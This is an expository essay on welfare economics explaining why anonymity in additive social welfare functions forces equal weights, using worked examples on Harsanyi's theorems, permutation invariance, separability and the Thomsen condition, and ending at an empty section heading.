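# Anonymity in additive social welfare functions: why every type gets equal weight and the same evaluation

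## Background: lotteries, types and additive welfare

A social welfare function is a rule for ranking the possible situations of a population. Many of these rules are additive, meaning that they assign a number to the situation of each person or group and rank societies with larger totals higher. Anonymity further requires that the ranking not depend on who is in which situation. If an additive rule satisfies anonymity, the same function must assign everyone's numbers, apart from constants that never affect a comparison, so each person or group gets equal weight and the same evaluation.

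Suppose there are three groups, A, B and C, whose members either get a decent income or do not. To compare societies, a planner needs only the chance of a decent income in each group. One society might offer 90% to A, 50% to B and 10% to C, written (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), and another (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). If the planner adds up the chances but doubles A's, the first society scores 2.4 and the second 1.6, although the two lists differ only in which group has which chance. A planner who insists that such swaps never matter cannot double A's chance. The same requirement rules out subtler favouritism, such as adding A's chance as it stands to the square roots of B's and C's.

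That still leaves the planner a good deal of freedom. One planner might add the three chances as they are and rank (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) equal to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), since both sum to 1.5. Another might add their square roots, which gives about 1.97 for the unequal society and 2.12 for the equal one. Both planners treat the groups alike, but they disagree about how bad it is for chances to be far apart, and anonymity does not settle this.

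### Outcomes, lotteries and profiles

An *outcome* is what finally happens to a person, such as an income level. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. A *type* is a person, or a group sharing the same circumstances, that the planner treats as one unit. Types are numbered s = 1, ..., n. The *conditional lottery* p_s is the lottery a person faces given that they are of type s, and a *profile* is a list (p_1, ..., p_n) with one conditional lottery for each type. In the case of A, B and C, a single probability described each p_s because there were only two outcomes.

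The *type probability* q_s is the share of the population that belongs to type s or, for someone who does not yet know who they will be, the chance of being type s. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, give an example with two types. A fifth of the population has rich parents and four fifths have poor parents, and everyone has an income of either $1 or $2. Children of the rich get $2 with probability 0.9, and children of the poor get $2 with probability 0.4. The profile consists of those two conditional lotteries, and the type probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

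A profile keeps the types separate because pooling them loses information needed to judge equality of opportunity. In the pooled population, half get $1 and half get $2, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. A society in which parents make no difference, and every child has an even chance of $1 or $2, has the same pooled distribution. A utilitarian planner who looks only at final incomes is therefore indifferent between the two societies, but someone who cares about equality of opportunity is not.

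The planner's *social ranking* is an ordering of profiles from better to worse. It has to be complete, meaning that the planner can compare any two profiles, and transitive, meaning that whenever profile X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, X is no worse than Z either. The ranking has an *additive representation* if there are functions V_1, ..., V_n such that one profile is at least as good as another exactly when its total

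V_1(p_1) + V_2(p_2) + ... + V_n(p_n)

is at least as large. Each V_s already includes whatever weight the planner gives to type s. For the planner who doubled A's chance, V_A was the doubled chance, and nothing in the sum marks off the "two" as a weight and the "chance" as an evaluation.

### Expected utility and its scale

The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If the outcomes are x_1, ..., x_k, with probabilities p(x_1), ..., p(x_k), then

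U(p) = p(x_1)u(x_1) + ... + p(x_k)u(x_k),

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, derived this formula from axioms about how a rational person ranks lotteries. The ranking must be complete and transitive. Mixing the same third lottery into two others must not change which of the two is better. And no lottery may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

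The utility numbers come from the person's attitude to gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) illustrates this with someone who likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries in between. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0, the utility of a strawberry is the probability p at which the person finds a strawberry for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. Suppose this probability is 0.5 for a strawberry and 0.3 for an apple. Replacing each fruit with its equally good gamble turns a coin toss between them into a gamble with a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 chance of a banana. Simply multiplying and adding probabilities therefore gives the coin toss a utility of 0.4, the average of the two fruits' utilities.

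The choice of 0 and 1, and of bananas and coconuts, was arbitrary. A different choice of endpoints would multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This is a *positive affine transformation*, and the axioms determine u only up to such a transformation.

Suppose a person's utilities for $0, $500 and $1,000 are 0, 0.6 and 1. A coin toss between $0 and $1,000 has expected utility 0.5, so this person prefers $500 for certain. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 3 gives 3, 9 and 13. The coin toss then has expected utility 8, so the person still prefers the certain $500. Cubing the original utilities gives 0, 0.216 and 1. The three amounts stay in the same order, but the coin toss, whose expected utility is still 0.5, now ranks above the certain $500.

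One can, however, compute the expected utility first and cube it afterwards. The coin toss then gets 0.125 and the certain $500 gets 0.216, which ranks them correctly, though these numbers are no longer averages. Any increasing function of U(p) represents the same preferences; positive affine transformations are special only because they preserve the averaging formula. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, warn that people sometimes misread von Neumann and Morgenstern on this point. The planner who added square roots was also transforming expected utilities. If a decent income has utility 1 and anything less has utility 0, each group's expected utility is its chance of a decent income.

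### Two arguments for adding up

The classic theorems of welfare economics left out uncertainty. That began to change with *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (Harsanyi 1953), which sketched in two pages the argument now called the impartial observer theorem. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) restated it and added a second argument, the aggregation theorem.

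The impartial observer has to rank societies without knowing which of their members they will be, and gives every position the same chance. A society of n people is then a lottery with n equally likely results. If the observer's preferences obey the expected utility axioms, the observer ranks societies by the average

W(p) = (1/n)(U_1(p) + ... + U_n(p)).

Someone equally likely to land in group A, B or C has a 50% chance of a decent income under both (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and so has no reason to prefer either. William Vickrey had proposed much the same idea in a paragraph in 1945. According to Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, the main difference between Vickrey's version and Harsanyi's is what the observer does not know. Vickrey's observer does not know their income but keeps their own tastes. In a footnote to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi also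 required the observer to judge each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it.

John Rawls made the device famous. He called it the original position and had the people in it choose behind a "veil of ignorance". In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) pointed out that he had used the idea before Rawls. He also objected to Rawls's decision rule, maximin, under which one judges every option by its worst possible outcome, arguing that a person who took this rule seriously could never cross a street.

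The equal weights of 1/n come from the assumption of equal chances, which critics have long disputed. They also depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured. Mongin and Pivato note that one can pick any positive number a_i, redefine person i's utility as U_i/(n·a_i), and write the same term with a_i as its weight, without changing the ranking of societies. So "equal weights" means little until someone fixes the size of each person's unit of utility. The observer does this implicitly when deciding how having a banana as Ann compares with having a banana as Bob.

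The aggregation theorem needs no such observer. Each individual ranks lotteries over whole states of society in line with expected utility, and society has a ranking of the same kind. The Pareto principle connects them. If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does society; if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. It follows, essentially because both society's utility and the individuals' utilities are averages over the same probabilities, that

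W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + ... + a_nU_n(p) + b,

with positive weights a_1, ..., a_n and a constant b.

Nothing in these assumptions favours equal weights. A society that gives Ann a weight of 100 and Bob a weight of 1 satisfies all of them. If Ann and Bob have the same utility function, their individual weights are not determinate, since only the sum affects the ranking. Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights could be unequal, and later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that they came out equal. This can always be done, so it doesn't help to justify equal treatment. Multiplying Ann's utility by 100, for example, reduces her weight to 1 but leaves the ranking unchanged. Greaves is otherwise sympathetic to the theorems, but accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that they support at most a weighted utilitarianism, in which some people's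 well-being may count for more than others'.

Equal weights are easy to assume without noticing. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a non-technical explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the aggregation theorem with two people and argues that utilities of (2, 0) must be as good as (1, 1). It considers a coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2), which gives each person 1 on average. The theorem's assumptions are enough to show that this toss is as good as (1, 1). But the explainer also treats (2, 0) and (0, 2) as equally good, which requires anonymity, an assumption it does not list. With weights of 100 and 1, (2, 0) scores 200 and (1, 1) scores 101, so they are not equally good. An appendix acknowledges that the original theorem allowed unequal weights.

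Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) count three defences in all in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*. The remaining one requires no lotteries and rests on separability, roughly the idea that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it.

### People and groups as types

Harsanyi's arguments are about individual people, whereas the rich and the poor in the parental-income example are groups. The word "type" covers both, and the algebra is the same, but the possible reasons for a given social ranking differ.

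Suppose first that a type is a person one might turn out to be. Then q_s is the probability of being person s, which is 1/n for each of n people if the chances are equal, and p_s is the lottery one would face as that person. The social ranking is then the preference of someone who doesn't know who they will be. They have at least some reason to treat the risk of being badly placed like any other risk, and to average over it.

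Suppose a type is a group whose members share circumstances they did not choose. Then q_s is the type's share of the population. These shares are equal if the planner divides people into fifths by parental income, and unequal if the planner divides them into a rich 20% and a poor 80%. Wienand and colleagues begin with equal shares and treat unequal ones separately. The conditional lottery is the distribution of incomes within the group, which the planner takes to be every member's prospect. This is a substantial assumption, because two children of poor parents may differ in health or in where they grew up, and a planner who sorts people only by parental income will not count the resulting gap as unequal opportunity. Finer types capture more of this gap, and the framework allows types with only one member.

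A planner who compares groups in this way faces no personal uncertainty, and may well object to A having a 90% chance and C a 10% chance, even though the average is 50%. An impartial observer might object too. Simon Grant and colleagues argued in 2010 that such an observer could treat "accidents of birth", the risk of being one person and not another, differently from "life chances", the risks that person then faces. Wienand and colleagues arrive at a sum of the same general form without asking their planner to rank gambles over identities.

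The observer and the planner also treat tastes differently. In the 1955 version of the observer argument, an observer who becomes a different person acquires that person's preferences as well as their income, so the utility function may differ between types. The planner who compares rich and poor sets individual preferences aside and applies a single utility function to everyone's income.

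## What the anonymity axiom says

To state anonymity exactly, write f for a profile (p_1, ..., p_n), and let σ be a permutation, which is any reordering of the numbers from 1 to n. Rearranging the lotteries in f according to σ produces the profile

σf = (p_σ(1), p_σ(2), ..., p_σ(n)).

In the profile σf, type 1 faces the lottery that type σ(1) faces in f, type 2 faces the lottery that type σ(2) faces in f, and so on. *Anonymity* requires f and σf to be equally good, for every profile f and every permutation σ of the types. This is the third axiom of Wienand and colleagues, who state it for types of equal size. Swapping the lotteries of two types of different sizes would also change how many people face each lottery.

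Under anonymity, all six ways of assigning chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to types A, B and C are equally good. This follows if swapping the chances of any two types makes a profile neither better nor worse. Swapping A's and B's chances turns (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.9, 0.1), and then swapping B's and C's gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.9). Every permutation is a sequence of such swaps, and the ranking is transitive, so the first and last profiles are equally good.

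The axiom applies only to pairs of profiles that contain the same lotteries, and it does not assume that social welfare is a sum. A planner who considers only the type with the worst lottery satisfies it, as does one who considers only the type with the best. The axiom requires indifference to swapping whole lotteries between types, before anyone's income is determined. Indifference to swapping final incomes would be a further requirement.

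### Other axioms with the same name

Economists also use "anonymity" for axioms that swap something other than lotteries between people. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) swap preferences. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a library, and Ann prefers the pool while Bob prefers the library. Peitler and Schlag's axiom requires the planner to rank the pool and the library the same way if Ann and Bob swapped preferences. The axiom links two social rankings, one for each assignment of preferences to people, whereas the lottery version compares two profiles within a single ranking. Peitler and Schlag's axiom therefore doesn't apply to a planner who has only one ranking, for one fixed set of preferences.

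We can sometimes swap two people's preferences even when we can't swap their lotteries. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) gives each person a separate set of possible outcomes, so it may make no sense to give Ann's outcome to Bob. But Ann and Bob both have preferences over complete lists of who gets what, so we can still imagine each having the other's preferences.

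The standard axiom in social choice theory permutes people's utility functions and holds every other fact about them fixed. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism*, find this hard to defend. If Ann works hard and Bob does not, someone who thinks Ann's effort earns her special consideration might object to a swap that gives Bob her utility but leaves the effort with her. Their version permutes utilities and personal facts together, so it only rules out favouring Ann on the basis of her identity alone.

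### Permuting both sides of a comparison

Some planners may object to anonymity but accept a condition that sounds weaker, which is that rearranging f and g in the same way should not change how they rank. Formally, f is at least as good as g exactly when σf is at least as good as σg, for every rearrangement σ. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, call this *permutation invariance*. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, call it "relative anonymity". Amartya Sen once called it simply "anonymity", so the two conditions are easy to confuse.

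Anonymity implies invariance, because if σf is exactly as good as f, and σg is exactly as good as g, then σf and σg must compare in the same way as f and g. The converse also holds when there are finitely many types and the ranking is complete and transitive. This is less obvious, because invariance does not directly compare a profile with its own rearrangement.

To see why, suppose a planner prefers f = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) to g = (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). Swapping A's and C's lotteries in both profiles turns f into g and g into f, so by invariance the planner must also prefer g to f, which is a contradiction. Assuming a preference for g leads to the same contradiction. Since the ranking is complete, f and g must be equally good.

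Some permutations take longer to come back to where they started. Let σ move B's lottery to A, C's to B and A's to C. Repeating it gives

(0.9, 0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.1, 0.9), (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5, 0.1).

If the first profile were better than the second, then applying σ to both would make the second better than the third, and applying it again would make the third better than the first. By transitivity, the first profile would be better than itself, which is impossible. A similar contradiction follows if the first profile is worse than the second. The argument works for any permutation of finitely many types, because repeating the permutation enough times restores the original profile. Asheim and colleagues prove the result using swaps and credit it to a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers.

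So a planner with a complete ranking of profiles over finitely many types cannot reject anonymity and keep invariance. The planner who counts A's chance twice has to give up both. This planner prefers (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). Swapping A and C turns each profile into the other, so invariance would require the planner to prefer (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) as well, which contradicts the original preference.

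An incomplete ranking can satisfy invariance without making rearranged profiles equally good. On the Pareto ranking, for example, one profile is at least as good as another only if no group has a lower chance in it. Rearranging both profiles in the same way never affects this, so invariance holds. But (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) are incomparable on this ranking, because A does better in the first and C does better in the second. This differs from being equally good, as we can see by raising A's chance in the first profile to 0.95. If the two profiles had been equally good, this improvement would have put the first ahead, but on the Pareto ranking they are still incomparable.

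Infinite populations raise another problem, because repeating a permutation may never restore the original arrangement. Suppose there is a person at every whole number, positive and negative. Everyone from 0 upwards has a good life and everyone below 0 has a bad one. If every life shifts one place to the right, the person at 0 gets the bad life that was at −1, and everyone else's life is as good as before. By the Pareto principle this is worse, although it only rearranges the lives, and each further shift makes things worse again. Anonymity for all permutations therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle in infinite populations. Goodman and Lederman point out that invariance does not, because the Pareto ranking satisfies it there too.

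With infinitely many people, invariance, the Pareto principle and completeness cannot all hold, a result that Goodman and Lederman trace to Askell (2018). Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare three worlds. Only the even-numbered people have good lives in the first, only the odd-numbered people in the second, and only the multiples of four in the third. Swapping the evens with the odds exchanges the first two worlds, so a complete and invariant ranking must make them equally good, just as it did when A and C traded places. Swapping the multiples of four with the odds shows that the second and third worlds are also equally good. The first world is then no better than the third, which violates the Pareto principle, because persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in the first and nobody is worse off. Goodman and Lederman respond by giving up completeness, but a planner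 with finitely many types can keep all three conditions.

### Which profiles the planner must be able to compare

Anonymity constrains a planner only if the planner also ranks the swapped profile. Wienand and colleagues ensure this by letting each type face any lottery with finitely many possible incomes from one common range, whatever lotteries the other types face.

Suppose that some types cannot face some lotteries. For example, group A's chance of a decent income always lies between 0.6 and 1, and group B's always lies between 0 and 0.4. Then no profile has a swapped counterpart, and a planner who gives A's chance double weight does not violate the axiom. If the ranges overlap, the axiom constrains the planner only within the overlap. Let A's chance range from 0.4 to 1 and B's from 0 to 0.6. A planner could add up the two chances but count every gain of A's beyond 0.6 twice and still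 satisfy the axiom, because the chances can be swapped only when both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

A different problem is that anonymity rules out no ranking if all types have to face the same lottery. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, consider an observer who faces one lottery over identities and a separate lottery over social outcomes. The social lottery is the same whoever the observer turns out to be, so every corresponding profile has the form (p, p, ..., p). Permuting such a profile leaves it unchanged, so even a ranking that gives Ann a weight of 100 and Bob a weight of 1 satisfies anonymity.

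Grant and colleagues chose this restriction to separate the risk of being one person or another from the risks that person faces, and they show how to extend their analysis beyond it. *Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem with a restricted domain* (Safra and Weissengrin, 2003) shows that the restriction still leaves enough for Harsanyi's observer theorem, which needs only "constant extended lotteries", in which the social lottery does not vary with the observer's identity. A set of profiles can therefore be large enough to yield a sum of expected utilities but too small for anonymity to affect the weights.

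Karni and Weymark (1998), in *An informationally parsimonious impartial observer theorem*, restrict the observer in a more useful way, to ranking only prospects with an equal chance of being anyone. As Grant, Kajii and colleagues note in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (2011), different people may still face different lotteries. Each type probability stays at 1/n while p_1, ..., p_n vary separately, so a swap can produce a new profile.

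The drawback is that the observer is never certain of being Ann. Harsanyi had assumed that an observer who is certain of becoming Ann would rank lotteries as Ann does, and this assumption no longer applies. Karni and Weymark need a stronger one. As Mori describes it, whenever two prospects differ only in the lottery that Ann faces, the observer ranks them as Ann would, despite the chance of turning out to be Bob.

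The axiom can still give the wrong answer, because Karni and Weymark's lotteries are over entire social alternatives. Suppose the only two alternatives are "Ann gets the cake" and "Bob gets the cake". In one prospect, Ann gets the cake if the observer is Ann, and Bob gets it if the observer is Bob, so the observer has cake either way. If we swap the two lotteries, the observer never has any. It would be absurd to call these prospects equally good in the name of impartiality. For the axiom to make sense, a planner has to describe outcomes from the position of the person who has them, as in "gets the cake", so that the same words mean the same thing for Ann and for Bob. At first sight, an income of $2 seems to pass this test.

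### Rich and poor families trading places

Wienand and colleagues describe a case that is hard for their own axiom. In one society, children of rich parents all end up with the low income and children of poor parents all end up with the high one. In another, the reverse happens. The two income profiles are permutations of each other, so they are equally good under anonymity. But an egalitarian could easily prefer the first society, in which rich and poor families trade places, to the second, in which the same families stay rich for another generation.

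Wienand and colleagues accept that this preference is plausible and that their axiom rules it out. They reply that they evaluate individuals' opportunities rather than the fortunes of dynasties, and that from this point of view a type's label has no moral weight beyond the opportunities that come with it.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who cares about dynasties. Such a person can still keep anonymity by treating each family line as a type and describing its outcome by two incomes, the parents' and the children's. The first society then contains one family line with (high, low) and one with (low, high), while the second contains (high, high) and (low, low). No permutation of the family lines turns one society into the other, so a planner who accepts anonymity can prefer the first.

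The objection can also be made about individuals, without mentioning dynasties. A child of poor parents has had a poor childhood. If two people have the same prospects as adults, but one grew up cold and hungry, their lives as a whole are not equally good, and a planner might want to give the better adult prospects to the one who had the worse start. A planner who looks only at adult income cannot take this into account. The obvious remedy is to include childhood in the description of the outcome, but if the types are "children of the rich" and "children of the poor", no child in the first group can have the childhood of a child in the second.

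### What to include in an outcome

The same difficulty arises for disabilities and tastes. Suppose people in group A have a disability that is expensive to live with and people in group B do not. One group will have a 90% chance of a decent income and the other a 50% chance. If outcomes are incomes, anonymity implies that it makes no difference which group gets the better chance, although the same income does less for someone who must spend much of it on care and equipment. Many people would want group A to have the 90% chance.

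Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, makes a similar complaint about Vickrey's observer, whose outcomes are "objective" circumstances such as income, educational qualifications and marital status. In Hammond's example, a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic may go to a match together. An observer who could turn out to be either of them must weigh being the cricket enthusiast at a baseball game against being the baseball fanatic at a cricket match. An outcome described only as "watches baseball" omits whose tastes the observer would have, which the observer needs to know to make that comparison.

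If the outcome is instead "watches baseball as a cricket enthusiast", the baseball fanatic can never have it, because all of the cricket enthusiast's outcomes include a love of cricket and none of the baseball fanatic's do. Hammond concludes that the two fans may have no outcome in common. As in the earlier case of two groups whose chances never overlap, no swap is then possible, so anonymity doesn't constrain how the planner weighs one fan against the other.

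That loss is serious because one can still rescale each kind of person's utilities separately. Hammond observes that shrinking everyone else's utilities far enough lets a single person dictate the ranking of any finite set of social states. Hammond's solution is to have the observer choose among different probabilities of becoming each person.

The version of anonymity in which personal facts move along with utilities offers another way out. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate it with two people and three alternatives:

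| Alternative | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | utility 1, hardworking | utility 0, not hardworking |
| y | utility 0, hardworking | utility 1, not hardworking |
| z | utility 0, not hardworking | utility 1, hardworking |

If x and y are the only alternatives, the anonymity axiom does not apply, because the two people have swapped utilities but not effort levels. A planner can then prefer x because the hardworking person is better off in it. Once z is also available, anonymity makes x and z equally good, since the two people have swapped everything. If the planner also accepts that two alternatives are equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both, then z and y are equally good. So x and y are equally good too, and the planner can no longer reward effort.

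The argument depends on z being possible. Blackorby and colleagues ensure this with a "richness" assumption, under which the planner can always find an alternative where the personal facts have moved along with the utilities. This is easy to accept for effort, since either person could have worked more or less hard. It may be acceptable for disability too if the types are individuals, because Ann could have been the one with the disability. But if a type consists of the people who have the disability, there is no possible society in which that type lacks it. Likewise, we can imagine Hammond's fans with each other's tastes if the types are two people who happen to like different sports, but not if the types are defined as "cricket enthusiast" and "baseball fanatic".

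Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, derive a variant that does not require anyone to acquire someone else's tastes. Suppose their observer has an equal chance of being each of several people. Two societies are equally good if every person's position in one can be paired with a different person's position in the other that the observer finds equally good. For example, the observer might find being the cricket enthusiast at a cricket match as good as being the baseball fanatic at a baseball game.

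But this requires the observer to know already which positions are equally good. Ma and Safra supply part of this knowledge by assuming that having the best possible outcome is equally good whoever one is, and so is having the worst. They defend this with Edi Karni's argument that people's preferences provide no ground for ranking one person's best outcome above another's. That may be true, but in the disability example there are other grounds. If the best possible outcome is a high income, someone who spends half of it on care is plausibly worse off than someone who can spend it all on other things, even if neither could have had a higher income.

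## Where the additive form comes from

Anonymity alone does not lead to a sum. Consider a planner who scores a profile of three chances as

3 × lowest chance + 2 × middle chance + 1 × highest chance.

This planner ignores which group has which chance, so all six arrangements of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 score 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.2. Raising any group's chance raises the score, but a group's weight depends on its rank, which can change when another group's chance does.

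Suppose the planner can affect A's and B's chances but not C's. The scores are:

| | C's chance is 0 | C's chance is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A has 0.4, B has 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| A has 0.2, B has 0.75 | 1.15 | 3.1 |

In moving from the first row to the second, A loses 0.2 and B gains 0.35. When C's chance is 0, C's weight is 3, A's is 2 and B's is 1, so A's weighted loss is 0.4 and B's weighted gain is 0.35. When C's chance is 1, A's weight is 3 and B's is 2, so the loss is 0.6 and the gain is 0.7. The planner therefore prefers the first row in the first case and the second row in the second, even though C's chance is the same in both rows each time.

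No additive representation can produce this reversal. C would contribute V_C(0) to both totals in the first column and V_C(1) to both in the second, so C's term cancels. The comparison in each column is then between V_A(0.4) + V_B(0.4) and V_A(0.2) + V_B(0.75), and the first sum can't be both larger and smaller than the second. Rewriting the planner's formula doesn't help, because the argument uses only the ranking.

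### Separability

*Separability* rules out such reversals. If type s faces the same lottery in profiles f and g, replacing it with the same new lottery in both does not change how the two profiles rank. Repeating this for one type after another shows that the ranking does not depend on the lotteries that f and g have in common, however many types face them.

This is Wienand and colleagues' second axiom. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, calls it "coordinate independence" and notes that it has many other names, including "strong separability" and "the sure-thing principle".

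Every additive ranking satisfies separability, because the terms of the unaffected types cancel. The surprising part is that the converse nearly holds too.

### From separability to a sum

Suppose the planner's ranking is complete, transitive, separable and continuous, and at least three types matter. Then it has an additive representation V_1(p_1) + ... + V_n(p_n), with every V_s continuous. Marcus Fleming proved the first theorem of this kind in 1952. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) contains the classic general version, and Wakker later showed that one of its technical conditions was unnecessary.

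A type matters if changing its lottery alone sometimes makes a profile better or worse. A ranking is continuous if, whenever f is better than g, small enough changes to the lotteries leave f better. The theorem also needs each type's possible lotteries to form a connected set, one that does not fall into separate pieces. Lotteries over incomes form a connected set because we can gradually turn any one into any other by shifting probability.

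Wienand and colleagues derive the condition that every type matters from a version of the Pareto principle. They call one lottery better than another if the planner would rather have everyone face the first than the second. Under this principle, giving any single type a better lottery must improve the profile. So every type matters unless the planner finds all profiles equally good.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem by counting equally valuable steps. Suppose a planner adds up square roots of chances, but we can observe only how the planner ranks profiles. We use a small improvement for C, from 0 to 0.01, as our unit of measurement. If C stays at 0, raising B's chance from 0 to 0.01 is just as good. To match the same improvement again, B's chance must rise to 0.04, since (0, 0.04, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0.01, 0.01). The next three steps take B to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25. B therefore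 reaches 0.25 in five steps, and in general a chance of x takes 10√x steps, so counting steps recovers the square roots.

Continuity ensures that each step is matched exactly by some chance for B, and we can measure the chances in between with a smaller measuring rod. Separability makes the steps interchangeable. Let a_1 and a_2 be the chances that A reaches after one and two steps, and define b_1, b_2 and c_1 in the same way. For the total number of steps to determine how good a profile is, (a_2, b_1, 0) and (a_1, b_2, 0) must be equally good, since each contains three steps.

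We prove this by comparing both profiles with (a_1, b_1, c_1). A's second step is worth C's first, so (a_2, 0, 0) is as good as (a_1, 0, c_1). B's chance is 0 in both, and by separability we can raise it to b_1 in both. So (a_2, b_1, 0) is as good as (a_1, b_1, c_1). B's second step is also worth C's first, so by the same reasoning (a_1, b_2, 0) is as good as (a_1, b_1, c_1). By transitivity, (a_2, b_1, 0) and (a_1, b_2, 0) are equally good.

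The theorem fails without continuity. *Leximin* compares the lowest chances in two profiles, then the second-lowest if those are tied, and then the third. It satisfies anonymity and separability, but it has no additive representation. It prefers (0.3, 0.3, 1) to (0.299, 1, 1), and would do so however small A's loss was. If it had an additive representation, we could cut A's rise from 0.2 to 0.3 into a thousand steps, and each step would have to be worth more than B's entire rise from 0.3 to 1. The same holds for any number of steps, so the value of A's rise would have to exceed every finite number, which is impossible.

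Wakker gives an example in which a few comparisons rule out an additive ranking. Let A's and B's situations be bad, middling or good, and hold C's fixed. A planner finds (bad, middling) as good as (middling, bad), and (good, bad) as good as (bad, good). If the ranking were additive, we could write these as two equations, add them and cancel the terms for "bad". Then (good, middling) would be as good as (middling, good), but the planner prefers (good, middling).

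Anonymity would rule out this planner, who favours A, but separability does not. Wakker argues that continuity has observable consequences when we combine it with the other axioms, even though no finite list of comparisons could refute it by itself.

### Why two types need another condition

With only two types, there is no third type C to link A and B. Separability then requires only that if one lottery is better for A than another, it is better whatever B faces. The lecture slides *Separable Preferences* point out that this condition is too weak to guarantee an additive representation. If each type's situation is a single probability, every rule that always counts a higher probability as an improvement satisfies the condition.

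One such rule doubles the lower of two chances and adds the higher. It also satisfies anonymity and continuity. On this rule,

- (0.1, 0.1) is as good as (0.3, 0), since both score 0.3, and
- (0.3, 0.4) is as good as (0.8, 0.1), since both score 1.0.

An additive representation would turn these into

V_A(0.1) + V_B(0.1) = V_A(0.3) + V_B(0),

V_A(0.3) + V_B(0.4) = V_A(0.8) + V_B(0.1).

If we add the equations and cancel V_A(0.3) and V_B(0.1), which appear on both sides, we get V_A(0.1) + V_B(0.4) = V_A(0.8) + V_B(0). An additive representation would therefore make (0.1, 0.4) as good as (0.8, 0). But the first scores 0.6 and the second 0.8, so the rule has no additive representation.

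The *Thomsen condition* requires that this kind of cancellation hold. Let a, b and c be lotteries for the first type and x, y and z lotteries for the second. If (a, x) is as good as (b, y), and (b, z) is as good as (c, x), then (a, z) must be as good as (c, y). Wakker shows that when exactly two types matter, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous additive representation if and only if it satisfies separability and the Thomsen condition.

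Debreu used a theorem by G. Thomsen about three families of parallel lines in a plane, and the Thomsen condition is named after it. Plot A's chance horizontally and B's vertically, and draw a curve through each set of equally good profiles. The ranking is additive if we can stretch the two axes so that all of these curves become parallel straight lines. For the planner who adds square roots, plotting the square root of each chance achieves this. For the rule that doubles the lower chance, each curve has a kink where the two chances are equal, and no stretching of the axes straightens them all.

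Wienand and colleagues also avoid the condition by assuming that splitting a type into two smaller types that face the same lottery does not change how good a society is. A society with two types then has the same value as one with four, to which the main theorem applies.

The lotteries of some types may also vary less freely than the theorem assumes. A type is *solvable* if, roughly, we can adjust its lottery to match any level of goodness between two given profiles. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that separability is enough for an additive representation if three types are solvable, or if two are and the Thomsen condition also holds. It also gives examples with fewer solvable types in which no additive representation exists.

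### How much freedom the terms have

Suppose V_1, ..., V_n and V'_1, ..., V'_n both represent the same ranking additively. Under the theorem's conditions, they can differ only as follows:

V'_s(p) = αV_s(p) + β_s.

The planner's ranking determines everything except the positive number α, which is the same for every type, and the constants β_s, which can differ between types. When we count steps, α reflects the size of each step, and β_s reflects the number at which we start counting for type s.

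For example, the planner who adds square roots could multiply all three terms by 10, then add 5 to A's term and subtract 2 from B's. Every total would become ten times the old total, plus 3, so the ranking would stay the same. Doubling only A's term would change the ranking. The profile (0.25, 0, 0) scores 0.5 and (0, 0.36, 0) scores 0.6, but after the doubling the first scores 1.0 and ranks higher.

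Squaring every total would also preserve the ranking, since the totals are never negative. But the square contains cross terms such as 2V_A(p_A)V_B(p_B), so it is no longer a sum with one term per type.

Anonymity makes the terms equal only up to constants, because adding a different constant to each term leaves the ranking unchanged. We can use the ranking to compare an improvement for A with an improvement for B, but not to determine whether A's term and B's term start from the same number.

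### Harsanyi's route through expected utility

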